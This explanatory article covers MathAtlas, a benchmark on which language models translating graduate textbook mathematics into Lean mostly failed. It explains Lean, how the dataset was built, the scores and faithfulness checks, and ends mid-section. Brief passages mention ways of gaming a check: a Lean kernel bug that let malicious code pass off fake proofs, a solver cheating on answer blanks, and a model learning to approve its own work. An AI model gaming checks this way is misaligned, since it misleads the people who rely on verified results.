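# MathAtlas: a benchmark on which language models failed over 90% of graduate-level formalization tasks

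## Formal mathematics and its automatic translation

MathAtlas is a benchmark that tests how well language models translate graduate-level mathematics from textbook prose into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check definitions, statements and proofs. Researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz published it in May 2026. It contains about 52,000 items from 103 graduate textbooks. The highest accuracy in their experiments was 9.8% on theorem-type statements and 16.7% on definitions.

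Formalization means writing mathematics in a formal language such as Lean, and autoformalization means having a machine do this from ordinary mathematical text. People usually formalize a proof to be certain that it is correct. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof depended on computer calculations that are hard to verify by hand, and some mathematicians doubted it. A large team settled the matter by producing a formal version, which took ten years. The amount of work involved explains the interest in automating formalization.

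### A statement in Lean

Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the project history in the Lean manual. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks mathematics written by a person or a model. Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, distinguishes it from better-known tools such as LaTeX, which typesets formulas without checking them, and Mathematica, which carries out computations but is not suited to building proofs. Lean is not itself an AI, though people now use AI to write Lean code.

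Take the sentence "The sum of two even integers is even." A beginners' tutorial by ZIB (2024), the Zuse Institute Berlin, uses it as a first example. With the names and the layout changed, the Lean version is this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_two_evens (x y : ℤ) (hx : Even x) (hy : Even y) :
    Even (x + y) := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics written in Lean, which defines `Even`. The keyword `theorem` begins the statement, and `sum_of_two_evens` is the theorem's name. `(x y : ℤ)` introduces two integers, `x` and `y`; ℤ is the usual symbol for the integers, and the colon means "of type". `(hx : Even x)` states the assumption that `x` is even and labels it `hx` so that a proof can refer to it. `(hy : Even y)` does the same for `y`. The colon after `(hy : Even y)` separates the assumptions from the conclusion, `Even (x + y)`.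 The proof follows `:=`, and `by` means that it is written as a series of commands.

Even here, the translator has to add the variables `x` and `y` and state the "for any two" that a reader of the English sentence supplies without noticing, because Lean requires both to be explicit.

The proof in this example is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the code but issues a warning (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*). `sorry` relies on an axiom named `sorryAx`, which can prove anything and should not appear in a finished proof, according to *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual. If the last `Even` were changed to `Odd`, the theorem would be false, but the code would still compile, meaning that Lean would accept it as well formed. To check whether a theorem in a long development depends on a `sorry`, a user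 can run the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom the theorem depends on. In autoformalization, the placeholder is useful mainly because it lets a person or a model write a statement and have Lean check its form without anyone having to prove it.

### Proofs, the kernel and Mathlib

If the user places the cursor just before `sorry`, Lean displays the state of the proof:

```
x y : ℤ
hx : Even x
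hy : Even y
⊢ Even (x + y)
```

The first three lines list what the proof may use, and the line after the symbol ⊢ is the goal that remains. Each command in a proof changes this display, until no goal is left. The following proof takes the same route as ZIB's, with a shorter last step:

```lean
theorem sum_of_two_evens (x y : ℤ) (hx : Even x) (hy : Even y) :
    Even (x + y) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hx
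  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hy
  use s + t
  rw [hs, ht]
  ring
```

Mathlib defines `x` as even if `x = r + r` for some `r`. The first `obtain` unpacks the assumption `hx` into an integer `s` and the fact `hs`, which is `x = s + s`. The second does the same for `y`, with `t` and `ht`. To show that `x + y` is even, the proof needs an integer whose double is `x + y`, and `use s + t` supplies it. Then `rw`, short for rewrite, replaces `x` with `s + s` and `y` with `t + t`. This leaves the equation `s + s + (t + t) = s + t + (s + t)`, which `ring` proves by the ordinary rules of algebra.

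Lean users call such commands tactics. A tactic is a small program that constructs part of a proof term, which is the full proof written in Lean's core logic. In that logic, every expression has a type. As the introduction to the textbook *Mathematics in Lean* explains, some expressions, like `2 + 2`, are mathematical objects; the claim `2 + 2 = 4` has the type `Prop`, for proposition; and a proof of a claim is an expression whose type is that claim. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type, which can be done mechanically.

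Lean's kernel does this job. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel is minimal and only checks proof terms. Users therefore do not have to trust the tactics. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but the kernel still checks any proof term it produces. The kernel can also have faults. In a release note for Lean (2026), dated 28 July, the developers report fixing a bug that let malicious code pass off a fake proof of any theorem, true or false, as valid. Such a bug matters a good deal to someone judging a machine-written proof, but it hardly affects MathAtlas, which does not grade proofs.

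The proof above could be shorter, because Mathlib already contains the result as `Even.add`. Writing `Even.add hx hy` after the `:=` would replace the whole list of commands. Most work in Lean builds on the library in this way. According to Rothgang's figures from August 2026, Mathlib held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically, from 770 contributors, and 28 maintainers decide what goes in. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says it has over two million lines and covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. So a translator working from an undergraduate text will usually find the concepts it needs in Mathlib, but whether this is true for a graduate text depends on the subject.

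### Three tasks with one name

A report that a machine has "formalized" some mathematics can refer to quite different achievements. One is translating a statement: going from the English sentence about even integers to the Lean code that ends in `sorry`. Another is producing a proof, which replaces the `sorry` with something the kernel accepts. The remaining task is translating a definition, so that Lean has the concept at all. If Mathlib lacked even numbers, someone could add them like this:

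```lean
def IsEven (n : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ r : ℤ, n = r + r
```

Here `def` introduces a new name, `Prop` means that `IsEven n` is a claim about `n` that may be true or false, and ∃ means "there exists".

MathAtlas contains proofs from its textbooks, but the reported scores cover only the translation of definitions and statements (theorems, examples and exercises). A model fails on a theorem when the Lean code it produces is malformed or has the wrong meaning. The benchmark does not test whether the model could have proved the theorem.

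Translating a single sentence into formal mathematics is often easier than proving it, but the translation is harder to grade. Lean's kernel can determine whether a proof is valid, but no comparable program can determine whether a Lean statement means the same thing as the English original. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, therefore calls autoformalization "a specification task, not merely a change of notation".

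Definitions deserve their own score because a theorem cannot be stated until its concepts are defined. Without `Even` in the library, the statement about even integers would produce an error, however well the translator understood the English. The sample code on Lean's home page first defines `IsPrime`, in one line, and then states that every number larger than 1 has a prime factor. The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs far more preparation. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from November, a proposed Lean version of the statement alone rests on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library does not yet have the necessary definitions.

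Min, He and colleagues (2026) argue that translating theorems one at a time implicitly relies on a library like Mathlib to supply the surrounding theory, and that in fields the library does not cover, building that theory is the main work. A benchmark drawn from graduate textbooks will often include such fields, and a model given only one theorem must then invent the missing concepts itself.

### Single replies and agents

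The method a system uses matters as much as the task. The systems tested on MathAtlas worked one-shot, with the model giving a single reply to each item. It had no tools, so it could not run its code through Lean and correct it. This would severely handicap a person learning Lean, because much of that learning comes from reading error messages.

An agent works in many steps and uses tools. In the experiments in *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), which used the proof assistant Isabelle instead of Lean, the agent could edit files, search for known facts, run automatic provers and view the current proof state. An agent that misnames a concept gets an error and can look up the right name, while a one-shot system that makes the same mistake fails the item.

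Mathematicians now use agents of this kind on their own research. Taylor recalls that in February 2026 formalizing a paper with a language model was "far from trivial" and the code very poor. By November, Liehr and colleagues were offering a basic set of prompts for coding agents, meant to handle any paper of under 150 pages that relies only on Mathlib and its own contents. In the same month as MathAtlas, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) presented AutoformBot, a system in which many agents work together, in *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*. They concluded that formalizing the core of graduate-level mathematics at scale was already technically and economically feasible. AutoformBot worked under very different conditions from the models tested on MathAtlas, so this conclusion does not necessarily contradict the 9.8% score on that benchmark.

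A few-shot prompt contains some worked examples, such as English statements with their Lean translations, before the item that the model is to translate, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. "Few-shot" describes the prompt and is unrelated to "one-shot" as used here, so a system can be both. The MathAtlas researchers ran several such systems.

The examples in a prompt can affect whether a translation succeeds. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, asked Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, to translate a problem about a linear function into Isabelle. Codex wrote `linear f`, but Isabelle had no ready-made concept by that name. When the researchers added a loosely related problem to the prompt, with an explanation of what a line is, Codex translated the statement correctly.

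### A short history of autoformalization

Earlier researchers had trained systems to translate mathematics into formal code, largely on artificial text generated by the Mizar proof assistant, since almost no collections paired ordinary mathematics with formal code. Wu and colleagues showed in 2022 that general language models could do some of this translation without special training. According to the survey *Thinking Machines* (2025), theirs was a first systematic attempt to translate statements with large language models. They checked Codex's translations of 150 school competition problems by hand and found 38 (25.3%) perfect. Misaligned definitions and concepts were the most common fault, in 46 of the 150. Training on Codex's translations still raised an automatic prover's success rate from 29.6% to 35.2% on miniF2F, a set of 488 competition statements formalized by hand.

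Wu and colleagues chose competition problems because Isabelle's libraries already had most of the background. Later benchmarks gradually gave up that advantage. ProofNet, from 2023, moved to undergraduate mathematics, and Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues later released a corrected version in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*. In 2025, *Autoformalization in the Wild*, by Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, made formalizing definitions a separate task, with examples from Wikipedia and research papers. The FATE benchmarks of the same year took harder problems from abstract and commutative algebra, but in sets of only 100. The Santa Cruz group instead extracted definitions, theorems, examples and exercises from whole graduate textbooks, whether or not Mathlib had the concepts to express them.

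## What the MathAtlas benchmark contains

MathAtlas consists of 52,052 passages from 103 graduate textbooks in 87 fields of mathematics, including real analysis, topology, category theory, probability and quantum groups. Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) call each passage an entity, meaning a span of ordinary text that someone could formalize. There are about 18,000 theorems (including propositions, lemmas and corollaries), 10,000 each of exercises, definitions and proofs, and 5,000 examples. Theorems, exercises and examples share one score because each becomes a theorem statement in Lean.

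### References and relations

Most of these passages depend on material elsewhere in the book, and MathAtlas records these dependencies as three kinds of references. An object reference is a named concept that the passage uses but does not define, such as "metric space". An entity reference is a mention of a particular item in the book, such as "Theorem 2.1" or "the previous lemma". A local variable reference is a symbol that the passage uses without introducing it.

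One of the three sample entities printed in the paper is an example from a differential equations textbook: "Find two fundamental matrices for the linear homogeneous system in Example 5.1.11." "Example 5.1.11" is an entity reference, and "fundamental matrices" is an object reference. A reader needs the earlier example to know which system of equations the passage is about.

Another sample, Definition 2.7.10, introduces invariant bilinear forms. A bilinear form takes two vectors, returns a number and is linear in each vector. The form (·|·) is invariant if

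(Xv|w) + p(v, X)(v|Xw) = 0

for all vectors v and w and every homogeneous element X of a Lie algebra, a kind of algebraic structure. "Bilinear form" and "Lie algebra" are object references. The passage introduces X, v and w but not p. By the rules that the researchers set for extraction, p is therefore a local variable reference, and a translator has to find its meaning elsewhere in the book. The same passage also defines a special case, "adjoint invariant", so this one entity may need two definitions in Lean.

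The remaining sample is a corollary from complex geometry about compact Kähler manifolds, which concludes that a certain map is a "dga-quasi-isomorphism". The corollary is only two short sentences long, but to write it in Lean, a translator needs definitions of differential graded algebras (the "dga"), their cohomology, and the manifolds.

A relation links a reference to the entity it refers to. For example, if one entity defines metric spaces and mentions topological spaces, a relation connects it to the entity that defines topological spaces. MathAtlas has about 193,000 object references, an average of 3.69 per entity. The researchers' system found a defining entity for 83.7% of them, which produced about 161,000 relations. The other 31,000 or so have no link, either because no passage in the collection defines the concept or because the system missed it. The system also matched nearly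 all of the roughly 17,000 entity references, which brings the total to the 178,000 relations the researchers report. The researchers also link proofs to the theorems they prove. Users can follow these links to trace what a theorem depends on. A theorem's dependency depth is the length of its longest chain of earlier concepts.

### How the researchers built the dataset

The researchers chose the textbooks and used software to extract the passages. Nougat, a neural network that reads academic documents, first converted the PDF files into text with machine-readable formulas. The researchers then filtered out pages such as indexes and glossaries.

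Next, gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, searched the text for entities. Its instructions were to copy each entity verbatim and record its type and any label. The instructions emphasized definitions most, because textbooks often place them in running text without a heading. If a paragraph answered the question "What is X?", the model had to extract it as a definition. It could extract a proof only if the book labelled it as one and it contained an actual argument.

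With a different prompt, the same model listed the references in each entity. It had to skip generic words such as "function" and choose the most specific term, so "Let G be an abelian group" gives "abelian group", not "group". With another prompt, used only for definitions, the model named the concepts each definition introduces. A definition can introduce several, and one example in the prompt covers union, intersection, set-theoretic difference, complement and disjointness.

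The researchers linked references to entities using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search over these lists returned candidates for each reference, and gpt-oss-120b then selected the right one or rejected them all. When several fitted, the system chose one from the same textbook if it could, and otherwise the highest-scoring match. A link can therefore lead to a different book, whose definition may differ slightly. For instance, only some authors require a ring to have a multiplicative identity.

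Finally, the researchers looked for each definition in Mathlib. They entered its text into LeanSearch, a search engine for the library, and had gpt-oss-120b pick one or none of the ten best candidates. The model looked first for a Lean definition with a similar name, such as `IsLocalRing` for "local ring". If there was none, it could infer the name from theorems that use the concept, but it could not propose a name that did not appear in the candidates. The dataset includes all ten candidates and the model's choice, so users can check the match.

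These matches show whether Mathlib already has a concept, but they are not reference answers. MathAtlas has no expert-written Lean version of each entity to compare with a system's output. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, which had helped build the benchmark, and it scored highest on definitions. Helping to build the benchmark did not give it the answers, because none of these steps involved translating an entity into Lean.

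### Quality checks

Patel and colleagues had annotators with at least an undergraduate degree in mathematics check 250 entities from the output, 50 of each type. The annotators counted an entity as valid if it was complete and had the right type. Overall, 90.4% were valid, including 98% of definitions, 94% of theorems, 94% of exercises, 86% of examples and 80% of proofs. The low figure for proofs does not affect the reported scores, which exclude proofs.

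These rates limit what even a perfect translator could score. If invalid entities can't be translated correctly, the limit is about 98% for definitions and about 93% for statements. The figure for statements is the average of the rates for theorems, exercises and examples, weighted by how many of each the dataset contains. Both limits are rough, since 47 valid theorems out of 50 would be compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 98%. Some faults are also harmless, such as when the software mislabels an exercise as an example, because the Lean statement is the same.

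A valid entity is not necessarily self-contained. The example about fundamental matrices is complete and has the right type, but no translator could formalize it correctly from its text alone. The highest achievable success rate for a system that sees only the entity is therefore probably below 93%, though the researchers did not measure how far below. Faulty extraction alone affects about one statement in 14, far too few to explain a failure rate above 90%.

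The annotators saw only what the software had extracted, so their check leaves open how many definitions and theorems it overlooked in the books.

They also examined 100 references, half object references and half entity references, and found 96% complete and correctly typed. In three of the four errors, the model had mistaken a label for a reference to another entity. For each of the 100 references, the annotators marked any correct targets among ten candidates. Of the links the system made, 91% were correct (precision), and it found 99% of the links the annotators considered correct (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 94.8%. The recall figure may be too high because when none of the ten candidates was correct, the researchers assumed that no correct target existed, although the search might have missed it.

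Wrong links do not lower any system's score, because the researchers did not give the links to the systems they tested. But errors accumulate in an analysis that follows links from concept to concept. If each link independently has a 91% chance of being right, a chain of ten links has only about a 39% chance of being entirely right.

### Access and publication

About 30% of the entities come from textbooks published by Springer. To comply with copyright law, the researchers released only the other 70%, roughly 36,000 entities, as a public "open split". They also provide code that anyone with access to the Springer books can use to generate the full dataset. The extraction model's output is partly random, so a regenerated copy may not match the original exactly.

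The open split includes all of MA-Hard, a subset of about 700 entities with the deepest chains of prerequisites. The best scores on the open split are within one percentage point of those on the whole dataset, so other groups can run a close equivalent of the main test without the Springer books. The researchers left some textbooks out of MathAtlas altogether because of copyright concerns, which they acknowledge could bias the data.

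The paper has ten authors, with Nilay Patel and Jeffrey Flanigan as primary authors. The US National Science Foundation supported part of the work. The May 2026 text does not name a conference or journal.

### Comparison with other datasets

The closest precedent for the definitions in MathAtlas is a set that Zhang and colleagues collected in 2025 from Wikipedia and research papers. It is about a hundredth of the size, with 100 definitions by Patel and colleagues' count, and its target language is Isabelle. Zhang and colleagues found that these definitions were harder for language models than the competition problems in miniF2F. Feedback from the proof assistant improved the models' ability to correct themselves by up to 16%, and supplying relevant material from Isabelle's libraries reduced errors from undefined terms by up to 43%. MathAtlas includes links and Mathlib matches that can provide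 this kind of material, but the reported scores come from systems that did not use them.

In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) are formalizing all 1,966 exercises in one graduate textbook, *Abstract Algebra* by Dummit and Foote, and have finished 430. The publisher, Wiley, allowed them to use the exercises as computer code for non-commercial research and education.

At least two of the authors, who are advanced graduate students or mathematicians with PhDs, check every exercise in Lean-GAP. A contributor first rewrites the exercise as a self-contained statement, adding any notation or assumptions that the book gave earlier. Many MathAtlas entities are difficult because they lack this context. The contributor then writes the Lean version or edits one that a language model produced. Once Lean accepts the code, a second person compares its meaning with the rewritten exercise and can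 send it back for revision. Lee and colleagues found this checking the most time-consuming part of the project.

Even careful people made mistakes. One exercise asks for a proof that the inverse of a product a₁a₂⋯aₙ is the product of the inverses in reverse order. The first hand-written Lean version had the inverses in the original order, and Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, noticed the error. Another error was in the textbook itself. An exercise about an odd prime p and a positive integer n involves the exponent pⁿ⁻², which is not a whole number when n is 1. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 2 is 0 and the exponent becomes 1. The statement then becomes that 1 + p does not leave remainder 1 on division by p, which is false. Aristotle, an AI theorem prover, found the counterexample n = 1, p = 3, and the team added the condition that n is at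 least 2. MathAtlas has no comparable repair step, so a system given a faulty exercise must formalize either the printed statement or the one the textbook's author meant.

Exercises that ask the reader to find something pose a different problem, because a theorem in Lean has to assert something. A translator who writes the answer into the statement has already solved part of the exercise. Lee and colleagues leave a blank for the answer, marked with `sorry`. A solver could cheat by filling the blank with a restatement of the question, so Lee and colleagues wrote a program to check that answers have the intended form. The MathAtlas example that asks for two fundamental matrices poses the same problem.

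Lee and colleagues also ran six systems on all 1,966 exercises. Five gave a single reply, and GPT-5 did best among them; at least some of its code compiled for 44.1% of the exercises. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could read Lean's error messages and try again, and it reached 95.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the meaning of the code, whether or not it compiled, and rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's as faithful. The team had not calibrated this judge against experts and uses its ratings only to compare systems. Judging by these ratings, retrying helped far more with getting code to compile than with getting its meaning right.

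Patel and colleagues also tested one of the single-reply systems, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B, a model trained for autoformalization. Its code compiled in full for 33% of the Dummit and Foote exercises and 23.2% of the MathAtlas statements. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different versions of Lean, but a gap in this direction is plausible because Mathlib covers much of a standard algebra course. The 60 exercises in the algebra book that every system failed were mostly in the advanced chapters, which Lee and colleagues attribute to gaps in Mathlib.

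*AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that gives experts an even larger role. Mathematicians wrote and audited the Lean statements for its 341 tasks, and the AI agents have to supply the proofs and any missing supporting definitions.

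## The reported scores and what "over 90%" covers

A translation counts as correct in MathAtlas only if it passes two checks. Lean first has to compile the code. A language model acting as a judge then compares the code with the textbook passage, and the translation is faithful if the judge decides that the two have the same meaning. The judge sees only code that has compiled, so a system's score is a product:

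correct share = share that compiles × share of the compiling code judged faithful

For gpt-oss-120b on definitions, 28.5% of the translations compiled and the judge accepted 58.5% of those, so 16.7% of all translations were correct (0.285 × 0.585 = 0.167). About 11.8% compiled but had the wrong meaning.

The 58.5% does not mean that the model captured the meaning of more than half the definitions, because the judge was never given the code that failed to compile. Some of that code may have expressed the right idea with one wrong library name, but the rule gives no partial credit, so it scores the same as nonsense.

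The compilation rate also caps the score. On definitions, 28.5% of gpt-oss-120b's outputs compiled, so at least 71.5% count as failures regardless of the judge's mistakes.

### Results for each system

Patel and colleagues tested eight models on statements. Other groups had trained six of them specifically for autoformalization: Herald, Kimina, ATLAS, two sizes of Goedel-Formalizer-V2, and ReForm. The other two, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, are general models, which the researchers guided with prompts. The researchers tested only the general models on definitions, because the specialized ones had been trained to translate theorems and could not adapt. The comparison omits two earlier systems that can handle definitions, Aria and LoC-Decomp, because their developers had not released the code.

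These are the main results on the whole dataset:

| Task | System | Correct | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | gpt-oss-120b | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Statements | ReForm 8B | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| Statements | gpt-oss-120b | 7.8% | 92.2% |
| Statements | Goedel-Formalizer-V2 | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| Statements | Kimina 7B | 2.3% | 97.7% |

The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. All eight models are fairly small by 2026 standards, and each experiment ran on a single graphics processor.

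On the whole dataset, 27.3% of Kimina's translations compiled, but only 2.3% were also faithful, so its low score is not due to malformed code. The table shows how differently the systems failed on statements in the open split, the public 70% of the dataset. For the two general models, it gives the results with their best prompt.

| System | Compiles | Faithful, of what compiles | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
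| ReForm 8B | 18.1% | 50.8% | 9.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.7% | 38.6% | 8.0% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 32B | 22.3% | 32.7% | 7.3% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2 8B | 18.9% | 37.6% | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 19.1% | 35.1% | 6.7% |
| ATLAS-L 8B | 20.1% | 16.9% | 3.4% |
| Kimina 7B | 27.1% | 8.1% | 2.2% |
| Herald 7B | 11.8% | 14.4% | 1.7% |

If the models were ranked only by how often their translations compiled, Kimina would come first and ReForm seventh. ReForm has the highest score because the judge accepted about half of its compiling translations, compared with one in twelve of Kimina's.

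ReForm's training may explain this. *ReForm* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, describes training it to alternate between writing a translation and checking whether the translation has the right meaning. The training rewarded accurate criticism as well as a correct final answer, so that the model would not learn to approve its own work automatically. The paper reports an average improvement of 22.6% across four earlier benchmarks. However, MathAtlas did not test the training method separately, and ReForm differs from the other models in other ways too.

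A large gap between the rates of compiling and correct code is common outside MathAtlas too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) describes tests of eight systems on 227 university-level statements under a similar rule, which required the code to compile and two judges from different model families to accept it. The gap ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points and was widest for an agent with tools, whose code compiled for 87.2% of the statements but passed both checks for only 57.7%.

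Most of the agent's failures were in code that compiled but was not accepted, whereas most failures on MathAtlas were in code that did not compile. The agent's code failed to compile for 12.8% of the statements and compiled without being accepted for another 29.5%. On MathAtlas's open split, about 82% of ReForm's translations did not compile, and only about 9% compiled with the wrong meaning.

### How the prompts affected the scores

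Patel and colleagues tried four prompts on each general model. Each prompt after the first added to or refined the one before. The first was a zero-shot prompt from Zhang and colleagues' work on definitions. The second added examples picked at random from Lean Workbook, a large collection of mathematics problems with Lean translations.

The third prompt had more detailed instructions. The model had to write any missing background theory itself and could produce several formal statements for one passage. Some entities need more than one, such as the definition of invariant bilinear forms that also defines a special case. The fourth prompt used annotated examples from graduate-level mathematics.

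The table gives the share of correct translations on the open split:

| Prompt | Definitions, 20b | Definitions, 120b | Statements, 20b | Statements, 120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 4.6% | 6.4% | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| With random examples | 7.7% | 13.8% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| With detailed instructions | 8.0% | 15.3% | 5.5% | 7.5% |
| With graduate-level examples | 12.0% | 17.0% | 6.7% | 8.0% |

With the zero-shot prompt, each model did about equally well on definitions and statements. The models scored higher on definitions only when the prompts contained examples. The scores of 16.7% and 9.8% therefore do not show that definitions are simply easier to translate.

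For gpt-oss-120b, random examples more than doubled the score on definitions, and the two later changes added 1.5 and 1.7 points. gpt-oss-20b gained most from the graduate-level examples, which added 4 points. On statements, no change added more than 1.3 points to either model's score, and the detailed instructions lowered gpt-oss-20b's score by 0.4 points.

The tasks differ mostly in how much of the additional compiling code had the right meaning. From the first prompt to the last, gpt-oss-120b's compilation rate on definitions rose by 14.4 points, from 13.0% to 27.4%, and its correct share rose by 10.6 points, about three quarters as much. On statements, the compilation rate rose by 5.2 points and the correct share by only 1.3, about a quarter as much. Lean accepted more of the model's statements, but most of the additional ones had the wrong meaning.

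*Beyond Compilation* found a similar effect from tools. It tested its agent with three tools switched on and off in every combination, and feedback from Lean accounted for most of the improvement in compilation. Nearly half of that improvement was code that compiled but that the judges did not accept.

Patel and colleagues also tried giving models the text that comes just before each entity in its book, since many entities use symbols introduced there. They expected this to help, but the best model's score fell by 2.9 points on definitions and 1.9 points on statements. They suggest that the extra text confused the models. They tested only the general models this way, because the specialized ones had not learned to use such context.

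### Whether the failure rate is over 90%

The best system on statements failed 90.2% of them, so "over 90%" is accurate for theorems, examples and exercises. It is not accurate for definitions, of which the best system failed 83.3%. The two can be combined using the approximate size of each group, about 33,000 statements and 10,000 definitions:

- correct statements: 33,000 × 9.8% ≈ 3,230
- correct definitions: 10,000 × 16.7% = 1,670
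- correct overall: (3,230 + 1,670) ÷ 43,000 ≈ 11.4%

The pooled failure rate is therefore about 89%. It is close to the rate for statements because MathAtlas has more than three times as many statements as definitions. Giving the two tasks equal weight would lower it to about 87%.

This calculation combines the scores of the best model for each task, ReForm for statements and gpt-oss-120b for definitions. If gpt-oss-120b did both tasks, it would get about 2,570 statements and 1,670 definitions right and fail on the other 90.1% of the total. For gpt-oss-20b, the scores on the open split imply a failure rate of about 92%. "Over 90%" is therefore roughly right for one model doing both tasks, but slightly too high for a user who can choose the better model for each.

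All these rates are averages over material that varies widely in difficulty. The best score on MA-Hard, the subset with the deepest chains of prerequisites, was 2.6%.

### Conflicting figures in the paper

The MathAtlas paper gives its best scores as 9.8% on statements and 16.7% on definitions in the abstract and main results, but as 10.5% and 20.3% in the introduction.

The higher pair appears again in the experiment that added preceding text, as the scores without that text. That experiment included only the general models, so the 10.5% should belong to one of them and not to ReForm. Yet gpt-oss-120b scored only 7.8% on statements in the main results. The added text is also 500 tokens (words or parts of words) long in the description of the method but 300 in the results.

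Another set of figures fits the higher score for definitions, 20.3%, but not the lower one, 16.7%. Patel and colleagues report that the best model correctly translated 27.9% of the definitions they had matched to Mathlib and 16.8% of the rest. The average over all definitions must lie between those two numbers, and it would be 20.3% if about a third of the definitions had a match.

The most likely explanation is that the researchers repeated their experiments and did not update every passage. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference on definitions, because the two scores are 3.6 percentage points apart and the margin of error with 10,000 items is less than one point.

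A separate problem is that ReForm's compilation rate (19.0%) and faithful share (48.4%) on the whole dataset multiply to 9.2%, not the reported 9.8%. Rounding cannot explain the difference. Someone may have confused the faithful share with the unfaithful share (51.6%), since 19.0% × 51.6% is 9.8%, but that match could be a coincidence. In all 22 rows of results on the open split, the two factors multiply to the reported score.

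These discrepancies matter only for whether the failure rate exceeds 90%. The pooled failure rate is still about 89% with 9.2% for ReForm, and about 87% with the introduction's higher pair of scores. The introduction's 10.5% would lower the failure rate on statements to just below 90%, at 89.5%.

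## When a formal statement means what the text says

The MathAtlas scores depend on whether a statement that compiles is also faithful, that is, whether it has the same mathematical meaning as the passage. Lean cannot check this. Mathematicians usually agree about particular cases, but they have no exact test for whether two statements mean the same thing.

Part of the difficulty is that one sentence can have many correct translations. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) notes that they may differ in names, structure or level of abstraction, and that two different sentences may share one translation. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, allow for this variety in their definition. They imagine all the Lean statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing a sentence, each with a probability. A candidate F is ε-faithful to the sentence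 if

Pr(Lean with Mathlib can prove F ↔ I) ≥ 1 − ε

where I is an accepted statement drawn at random and ↔ means "if and only if". With ε = 0.05, F has to be provably equivalent to the accepted version at least 95% of the time.

This definition still depends on what mathematicians would accept, which nobody can list. It is also too broad. Lean can prove that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational, and any two provable statements are logically equivalent, so "5 is prime" would count as a perfectly faithful translation of "√2 is irrational". A participant in a Lean community discussion doubted that any formal definition could succeed, because expressing an idea in Lean means linking formal language to informal language, and no formal argument can settle whether the link is right.

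### Compiling, provable and faithful

Code can compile without being faithful to the text. For example, the false statement that the sum of two even integers is odd compiles. Being provable doesn't make a statement faithful either. "5 is prime" is provable, but it is the wrong theorem if the book was discussing √2. A faithful statement can also be unprovable, because a faithful translation of a false claim is false. One example is the faulty exercise in Dummit and Foote, which fails when n is 1. A faithful statement of an open conjecture has no known proof.

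A faithful translation can look very different from the reference answer. If the reference conclusion is `Even (x + y)`, a translator could write `∃ k, x + y = 2 * k`, which has the same meaning but shares few symbols with it. A measure of textual similarity would rank this translation below `Odd (x + y)`, which differs from the reference by one word but has the opposite meaning.

### Statements that compile and mislead

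The keyword `example` introduces a theorem without a name. Each piece of code below compiles if it follows the line `import Mathlib`.

```lean
example (a b : ℕ) : a - b + b = a := by
  sorry
```

This statement is false, although it looks like a basic rule of arithmetic, because `a` and `b` are natural numbers, for which Lean's subtraction stops at 0. If `a` is 2 and `b` is 5, then `a - b` is 0 and the left side is 5. Nobody can therefore replace the `sorry` with a proof. A translator could repair the statement by using the integers, ℤ, or by adding the assumption `(h : b ≤ a)`.

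The same convention can make a statement too easy to prove. Over the integers, `0 ≤ a ^ 2 + b ^ 2 - 2 * a * b` means that (a − b)² is never negative. The statement holds trivially over the natural numbers, because every natural number is at least 0.

Division has a similar convention:

```lean
example : ¬ ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := by
  sorry
```

A textbook might say that the equation 1/x = 0 has no real solution. In Lean it has one, x = 0, because division by zero returns 0. Lean functions must return a value for every input of the right type, and Mathlib's developers chose 0 so that users wouldn't have to prove a denominator is nonzero each time they write a fraction. The faithful version excludes zero: `¬ ∃ x : ℝ, x ≠ 0 ∧ 1 / x = 0`.

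The order of "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) can change a concept into a different one:

```lean
def VersionA (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ x : ℝ, ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ δ > (0 : ℝ), ∀ y : ℝ,
    |y - x| < δ → |f y - f x| < ε

def VersionB (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ ε > (0 : ℝ), ∃ δ > (0 : ℝ), ∀ x y : ℝ,
    |y - x| < δ → |f y - f x| < ε
```

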